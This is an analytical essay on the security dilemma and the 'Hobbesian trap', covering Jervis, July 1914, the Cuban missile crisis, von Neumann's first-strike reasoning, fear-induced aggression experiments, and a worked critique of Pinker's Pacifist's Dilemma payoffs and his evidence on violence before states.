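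The security dilemma and the Hobbesian trap can each exist without the other. Two countries with strong fortresses may compete in arms spending for decades although neither could gain by attacking. Schelling's householder and burglar have had no arms race and may still shoot. The dilemma becomes a trap when striking first gives an advantage and each side's forces are vulnerable, because a government that bought weapons for safety is then safest using them early. Jervis gives the small-scale example of a policeman in a dark alley facing a suspect who seems to be holding a weapon. He thinks this situation can explain many shootings of innocent people, though he allows that racism may also play a part.

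Scholars argue most about July 1914. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, and Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France two days later. Germany planned to beat France before the slower Russian army was ready, so each day of Russian preparation left Germany less time. According to Jervis, both sides thought that whoever moved first could break into the other's territory and disrupt its mobilisation, and each knew that the other thought so.

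Britain and Germany were just as hostile at sea as on land, but neither navy rushed to strike at the start of the war. Everyone knew that mines, submarines and coastal guns made it foolish to attack a fleet in port, so both navies prepared to defend themselves. The armies' leaders didn't realise that trenches and machine guns gave the defence an enormous advantage on land too. Jervis thinks that if they had known this, each side would have run for its own trenches rather than the enemy's territory. In his terms, Europe's weapons put it in the fourth case, but the armies' leaders believed they were in the first.

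None of this proves that fear caused the war. The German historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany was making a bid for world power. Butterfield rejected this and, according to a Mises Daily article, stressed Germany's justified fear of growing Russian strength. But that fear was about what Russia would be able to do years later, so a war fought because of it would be preventive, not pre-emptive. Bismarck, the first German chancellor, had called preventive war suicide from fear of death, though Jervis also quotes him saying that no government that thought war inevitable would let its enemy choose the moment.

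Jervis finds the choice between German ambition and German fear partly misleading, since German leaders saw war as the best way both to expand and to avoid decline. The trap's central motive, fear of being second, explains why a war in the Balkans reached Belgium within a week much better than it explains why Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia. That attack was not a response to an expected Serbian invasion.

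### Fear or conquest?

An aggressor has good reason to claim that it is afraid. The political scientist Randall Schweller made a more theoretical version of this point in 1996. He argued that if every state wanted only security, none would have anything to fear, so the security dilemma requires either a real predator or a mistaken belief that one exists. Hobbes's conquerors and the committed aggressors in Baliga and Sjöström's model are real predators in this sense.

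Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, concedes that behaviour alone seldom shows whether a state acted from hope of gain or fear of loss, because both can produce the same hostile acts. He looks instead at what leaders said in private. If they were caught in a security dilemma, they should have regretted the conflict, welcomed measures that made both sides safer, and passed up chances to expand that their safety did not require. Even archives can leave the motive unclear. Recent scholarship suggests that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to press the West over Berlin, which looks like ambition. But he cared about Berlin largely because he wanted to prop up East Germany and keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands, which looks like fear. Jervis also points out that a state can be so insecure that no reasonable concession would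 reassure it, and conciliating it is then as useless as conciliating a conqueror.

Andrew Kydd replies in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that a peaceful government can often prove that it is peaceful by doing something an aggressor would be unwilling to do. In December 1988 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A government planning to invade the West would have needed those divisions and would be unlikely to withdraw them. Kydd's argument gives some support to the sceptics, since hostility that lasts through many chances for such gestures suggests that at least one side wants more than safety. The argument applies less well to a crisis like July 1914, when a general who believed he had only days to act could not spend months sending signals.

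In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) distinguishes "greedy" states from insecure ones when discussing how the United States should treat China and Russia. The usual prescription for a greedy state is deterrence and military strength, but the same measures may increase the fear that makes an insecure state dangerous.

### Testing for attack from fear

*Preemptive Strike* (2013), by Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, tested in a laboratory whether people attack from fear when they have nothing to gain by conquest. Each of two people could press a button that cost the presser a little money, cost the other person much more, and stopped the other from striking back. If neither pressed it, both kept all their money. The only sensible reason to press was therefore fear that the partner would press first. People attacked more often in this game than in a version where only one person had a button. Spite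 could have led people to press in either version, so the difference points to fear.

The same three researchers repeated the game with 176 people in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-Induced Aggression* (2017), dividing them into groups on trivial grounds. Fear again led to attacks, but spite did not, and people were no more likely to attack a member of the other group than one of their own. These experiments show that fear alone can lead people to attack, even when they have no quarrel and know of no aggressor among them. However, the players were strangers who could not talk to each other, and they played for small sums. Governments can talk to their rivals and have far more to lose from a mistake.

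In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), Dan Reiter counted a war as pre-emptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked soon. Of 67 wars between states since 1816, he found three that qualified: the First World War, China's intervention in the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. He found other motives in these three as well. He suggested that governments hold back partly because the side that strikes first looks like the aggressor. In October 1973, for example, Israel's leaders expected an Egyptian and Syrian attack within hours but decided against an air strike for fear of losing American support.

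Reiter's count is good evidence that few wars begin this way. It is weaker evidence about how dangerous the trap is for those in it, because he counted wars and not the crises in which striking first would have been an advantage. Three wars would mean that half of these crises ended in attack if there had been six of them, but only 1% if there had been 300. The count also leaves out arms races and preventive wars, which may account for much of the harm fear causes. Even a few wars can kill a great many people, and one of the three he counted is the First World War, though whether it belongs in the count depends on how one interprets the events of July 1914.

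Field (2014), in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn’t Occur*, asks why the nuclear attack that people feared most after 1945 never came. John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, believed that the United States and the Soviet Union were in a prisoner's dilemma and that the only rational policy was to attack at once. By this argument, the stronger side should strike to destroy the other's forces, and the weaker side should strike before it lost its own. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff took a similar view, writing in 1947 that in atomic warfare, offence "will be the only general means of defense". Presidents Truman and Eisenhower both seriously considered a first strike, but neither would approve an unprovoked surprise attack.

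Field concludes that von Neumann's logic was sound but his picture of people was wrong. In his view, deterrence worked because leaders were not purely self-interested calculators, as the theory assumed they were. People in experiments likewise often cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. But the logic also depends on the payoffs von Neumann assumed. Suppose that peace is worth 3, a first strike that disarms the enemy 4, and a first strike that brings nuclear retaliation −100. Attacking a peaceful rival is then better than leaving it alone only if the chance of disarming it completely is above 99%. Once both sides had forces that could survive an attack, even an entirely selfish leader had good reason to wait.

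Field's explanation is more persuasive for the years before 1949, when only the United States had the bomb and could have used it without fear of nuclear retaliation.

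## Pinker's name for the trap and his evidence (2000 onward)

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), his book on why violence has declined, Steven Pinker describes two neighbours who would each rather not hurt anyone but are tempted to kill first. He writes that this paradox is "sometimes called the Hobbesian trap", and doesn't claim to have named it, though he often gets the credit. *The Logic of the Hobbesian Trap* (2016), a blog post, reproduces the passage. Pinker had already used the phrase in *The Blank Slate* (2002), a defence of the idea that evolution gave people an inborn nature.

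The phrase probably grew out of Pinker's reading of the philosopher Jonathan Glover, whose *Humanity* (2000) asks how people came to commit the atrocities of the twentieth century. One part of the book, "War as a Trap", has chapters on the trenches, on 1914 and on 1962. *Behold the Man* (America's Future, 2001), a hostile review, quotes Glover's expression "the trap of Hobbesian fear", which he uses to help explain why soldiers fought in the trenches. Pinker reviewed *Humanity* for the *New York Times* in October 2000, where he already discussed the armed householder and the Cuban missile crisis. Glover's expression is similar to Pinker's, though that doesn't prove that Pinker took it from him. Others had used similar terms before either of them. Butterfield had called the fear between states "Hobbesian", and Wight wrote of "the Hobbesian predicament", meaning the difficulty that former enemies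 have in trusting each other.

Glover's idea of a trap is wider than Pinker's. Mulvey's (2001) review of Glover's book, also titled *Humanity*, explains that Glover thinks leaders can also be trapped by the consequences of policies they have already begun. In a later talk, summarised in Asia Society's *Why Humanity Can't Move Past War*, Glover distinguished mutual fear from a cycle of defeat and backlash. His example of backlash was Hitler, who in 1940 made France accept defeat in the railway car where Germany had signed the 1918 armistice. A country can start a war out of resentment without expecting anyone to attack it.

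### Competition, fear and deterrence

Pinker links Hobbes's three causes of quarrel in a chain. The chain starts with competition, because people who could gain by killing each other have reason to be afraid, and that fear tempts each of them to strike first. Pinker adds that even someone who knows his neighbour began with no hostile plans can feel this fear and temptation.

Pinker says this reasoning can go on "ad infinitum", but in Schelling's model it never starts if both sides know that the risk of attack is small. Pinker's version therefore needs something like the hidden aggressors in Baliga and Sjöström's model. He starts from competition, which more or less provides them.

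One way out of the trap, as in Schelling's account, is to deter attackers by being able to survive an attack and retaliate. But the threat has to be believable, and revenge does little good to someone who has already lost everything. People who rely on deterrence therefore have to show that they will retaliate for even small insults, which is how Pinker explains Hobbes's third cause, glory.

Deterrence can lead to feuds, because each side tends to think its own revenge was fair and the other's excessive. Pinker has more confidence in Hobbes's remedy, the state. A judge has no part in the quarrel, so self-pity is less likely to inflate the penalty, and the person punished has less reason to take revenge on his neighbour.

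### Kennedy and Khrushchev

Pinker's main example of an escape from the trap in *The Blank Slate* is the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and demanded their removal. Pinker writes that Khrushchev remembered two world wars fought on his country's soil, and that President John F. Kennedy had received a graphic briefing on what an atomic bomb would do.

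Kennedy had also read *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's account of how the First World War began, which came out that spring. According to Pagliarini (2021), Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev in July, three months before the crisis, about how often misunderstanding and "mutual irritation" had helped cause past wars. During the crisis Khrushchev wrote to him about a rope with a knot of war tied in it, saying that the harder they pulled on the ends, the tighter the knot would become, until somebody had to cut it. Both men then made concessions that many of their advisers opposed. Pinker thinks they could do this because they had identified the trap and so shared the goal of getting out.

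Two players in a prisoner's dilemma can understand their position perfectly and still attack. In a stag hunt, understanding is most of what the players need to avoid attacking, provided that each also knows that the other understands. Pinker calls this common knowledge in his 2025 book, *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows*. A private letter between two leaders is one way to create it.

It is less clear that Kennedy and Khrushchev were in a Hobbesian trap. In Khrushchev's image of the knot, two sides raise the stakes until neither can back down, but neither strikes early for fear of being struck. The image better fits Glover's wider idea of leaders caught by their own policies. The sociologist Andreas Glaeser gives another explanation in *Driving Toward Nuclear War*, arguing that dynamics between institutions drove both leaders to the brink. One of these dynamics began when military units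 left their peacetime footing. This resembles Schelling's warning systems more than his householder, because the danger comes partly from what organisations do once they are on alert.

Accounts also differ on how close the two countries came to war. In *Frequently Asked Questions about The Better Angels of Our Nature*, Pinker relies on more recent histories in which both governments tried desperately to get out of the crisis and conceded more than they had to. He borrows the political scientist John Mueller's comparison of such a crisis to a ladder, on which the leaders became more afraid of the height at each rung and looked for a way down. A Cambridge Blog post about a new book goes further, claiming that crises almost never turn into wars nobody intended and that the risk in 1962 was much lower than most people think.

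On this account, fear mostly discouraged attack in 1962, the opposite of what the trap predicts. The leaders seem to have feared the war itself more than being attacked first, so they had more reason to wait than to strike. The crisis is good evidence that leaders can see the danger of a trap and avoid it, but weaker evidence that they were already in one.

### The Pacifist's Dilemma

Pinker assigned payoffs to the problem in *The Pacifist's Dilemma*, part of the last chapter of *Better Angels*. Two sides each choose between peace and aggression. If both choose peace, each gets 5. If one attacks a pacifist, the aggressor gets 10 and the pacifist loses 100. If both attack, each loses 50. Pinker says the numbers are arbitrary but capture the structure of the tragedy.

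These numbers form a prisoner's dilemma, as Pinker says. If *p* is again the probability that the other side attacks, choosing peace is worth 5 × (1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 5 − 105*p*. Attacking is worth 10 × (1 − *p*) − 50*p*, or 10 − 60*p*. Attacking is therefore always better, by 5 + 45*p*. This advantage rises from 5 against a neighbour who is certain to be peaceful to 50 against one who is certain to attack.

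Fear makes aggression more attractive in this game, but aggression would be the better choice even without fear. In Pinker's verbal description, by contrast, people who wouldn't hurt a fly attack because they are afraid. He still writes that the game produces a "mutual fear of attack", which he calls the Hobbesian trap. He also conflated the two situations in *The Blank Slate*, where he says that the prisoners in the original story cannot stay loyal because each fears that the other will betray him. Each prisoner does better by betraying his partner even when the partner is certain to keep quiet.

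Pinker then adds a state that punishes aggressors. He suggests a penalty three times as large as the advantage of aggression over peace. That advantage is 5, so the penalty is 15. If the state applies it to every attack, victory is worth −5 instead of 10 and war is worth −65 instead of −50.

Peace is now the better choice against a peaceful neighbour, since 5 is more than −5. But it is still the worse choice against an aggressor, because defeat is worth −100 and fighting back −65. If *p* is the chance a person gives to his neighbour attacking, peace is worth 5 − 105*p* and attacking is worth −5 − 60*p*, so attacking is better whenever *p* is above two ninths, or about 22%. At 10%, peace is worth −5.5 and attacking −11. At 40%, peace is worth −37 and attacking −29, so attacking is the better choice even though he knows the state will punish him.

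The penalty has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Pinker writes that it makes peace more attractive than war, but this is true only for people who are reasonably confident that their neighbours will keep the peace. The penalty would have to be more than 50, ten times the original advantage, to make peace the better choice in every case. The ruler in the first section needed only a mild penalty because being attacked while holding back was only slightly worse than fighting, whereas in Pinker's game it is 50 points worse.

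This result fits Pinker's account of the state better than his own description of the numbers does. He argues that a referee gives each side less reason to strike pre-emptively, so the other can relax, and the first then has even less reason to strike. This can happen only once the penalty is in place, because each person's best choice then depends on how dangerous he thinks the other is. In Pinker's original game, a relaxed neighbour is simply easier to exploit.

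The same method works for some of Pinker's other explanations for the decline of violence. He thinks that trade makes peace more profitable, and he supposes that it adds 10 points to the value of peace. He also supposes that 80% of the gain from victory and the loss from defeat is male pride, which would count for much less if women made the decisions.

| Change to the game | Peace | Victory | Defeat | War | Attack is better when *p* is |
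|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10 | −100 | −50 | at any level |
| The state takes 15 from attackers | 5 | −5 | −100 | −65 | above 22% |
| Trade adds 10 to peace | 15 | 10 | −100 | −50 | above 9% |
| Pride no longer counts | 5 | 2 | −20 | −50 | never high enough |

Pinker says that trade takes the worry about attack "off the table", because a trading partner has no incentive to attack. With these numbers, that holds only if each partner is at least 91% sure that the other won't attack. A larger gain from trade would allow more doubt, but enough doubt would always bring the fear back, as long as losing is worse than fighting.

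Only the last row has no trap, because defeat there is less bad than war. Pinker admits that this may be a luxury. Where invaders could arrive at any moment, defeat can be catastrophic for women and men alike, and a society that chose peace on these grounds might not survive.

He also cautions that a government that punishes everyone, peaceful or not, makes people poorer without making them safer from one another. The punishment takes the same amount from all four outcomes, so attacking keeps the advantage it had before.

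### Violence before states

Pinker's main historical evidence is that people died violently much more often when they had no state. The Independent's review of *The Better Angels of Our Nature* gives his central figures. In prehistoric skeletons, violence accounts for 15% of deaths on average and as many as 60% at the worst sites. Studies of more recent societies without states show about 500 war deaths per 100,000 people a year. In the twentieth century, war and other political conflict killed about 60 per 100,000 a year, or 3% of all deaths.

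These figures compare stateless societies with the modern world, which differs from them in much more than government. Pinker's more relevant claim is that violent death fell about fivefold when bands, tribes and chiefdoms came under the first states. In *The Decline of War and Conceptions of Human Nature*, Pinker (2013) says a little more cautiously that the rate of death in war among tribes without government was "probably five times" that of early settled states.

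Anthropologists have criticized the samples. In his 2013 essay *Pinker's List*, R. Brian Ferguson went through the archaeological sites one by one and argued that they were selected cases with unusually many war deaths, so their average does not represent prehistory. Pinker wrote in his answers to readers that his general rule was to use sources without an ideological agenda and to plot each data set whole. This rule protects against picking the best examples from a list, but it doesn't help if whoever compiled the list had already picked the violent sites.

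Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg raised a different problem in the same year. They examined 148 killings in 21 societies of mobile foragers, who hunt and gather in small bands that move from place to place. More than half of the killings had a single killer, and most came from personal quarrels, family disputes, accidents or executions within the group. Few looked like war. This makes it less likely that many of the killings came from a trap in which neighbouring groups each feared a raid by the other, though it doesn't show that these societies were peaceful, since killings within a group are also violence.

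In 2023, Joerg Baten and colleagues published a larger collection of evidence from more than 3,500 skeletons found across the Middle East, dating from about 12,000 to 400 BC. Head injuries and weapon wounds were most common between about 4500 and 3300 BC. They then became rarer for well over a thousand years, while the region's first states were growing, and more common again after about 1500 BC. The fall is roughly what Pinker would expect, but the later rise is harder for him to explain because the region had already had states for many centuries.

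### Fear, gain or revenge

Even if the fivefold fall is correct, it doesn't show that people had been killing each other out of fear. A state that punishes raiders makes raiding less profitable. Its courts give injured families an alternative to revenge, and its protection gives everyone less reason to strike first. All three would reduce violence, and counting skeletons doesn't show how much each contributed.

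*The Logic of the Hobbesian Trap* says that escape from the trap probably explains the huge difference in homicide between hunter-gatherers and modern states. Pinker's own account of motives gives this only limited support. He writes in *Better Angels* that some tribes and chiefdoms, such as the Yanomamö of the Amazon and the Greeks in Homer, went to war for gain or revenge, either to abduct women or to avenge earlier abductions. In the 2013 article he lists four motives for violence (exploitation, dominance, revenge and ideology), and fear is not one of them. Perhaps he regards a frightened first strike as a kind of exploitation, which he defines as harming someone who stands in the way of something the attacker wants. The attacker could want safety, but Pinker's examples are plunder, rape, conquest and the removal of rivals.

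Fear comes into the article later, as a response to predators, which is also the order in Hobbes. Pinker writes that government makes it unprofitable to attack for gain, and that this "in turn" reduces a potential victim's temptation to strike first. The state could then have a larger effect than its punishments alone would produce, because deterring each predator also calms several people who were afraid of him, though nobody has measured how much larger.

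People in stateless societies sometimes seem to have felt trapped. In *The Blank Slate* Pinker quotes a man in New Guinea who complained that war destroys gardens and pigs and kills relatives, and that nobody likes it, and then said, "But one cannot help it." Pinker also mentions Yanomamö men who thought their feuds were futile, a few of whom refused to go on raids. These men plainly preferred peace, but the complaint fits a cycle of revenge as well as it fits fear of a first strike, because someone who must avenge a brother or lose his reputation might say the same thing.

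Pinker's remarks on peacekeepers come closer to a test. He reports that countries hosting international peacekeepers have a lower risk of war, even though the peacekeepers are often lightly armed or unarmed. Such a force can do little to punish a determined army, but it can watch both sides and tell each what the other is doing, which should matter most where the problem is fear. Still, a government that lets peacekeepers in may already want peace, and Pinker also says that third parties can shame an aggressor.

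Robert Jervis reviewed the book favourably in *Pinker the Prophet* (The National Interest, 2011). He accepts that violence has declined and puts the burden of proof on those who deny it, but he is less sure of the explanations. He agrees that without law and the power to enforce it, "both self-defense and self-aggrandizement produce a violent world", but he doesn't try to say how much each contributes. He also thinks Pinker underrates an old problem with Hobbes's remedy. A government strong enough to stop its subjects from murdering each other can kill them itself, and may kill more than it saves.

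The review in The New York Review of Books adds that the same monopoly of force that let states suppress small raids also let them organise much larger wars. Jervis notes that wars between states continued while other kinds of violence declined, and that the decline of war came later and may have different causes. Hobbes's argument gives reason to expect this delay, since the kings who disarmed their subjects still had nobody above them. It does not explain the long peace among the great powers since 1945. Pinker doubts that nuclear weapons are the reason, because the Second World War had already shown how destructive a conventional war could be. Jervis replies that if the fear of annihilation did keep the peace, those years were partly a game of Russian roulette, and surviving them is weaker evidence that the world has become less violent.
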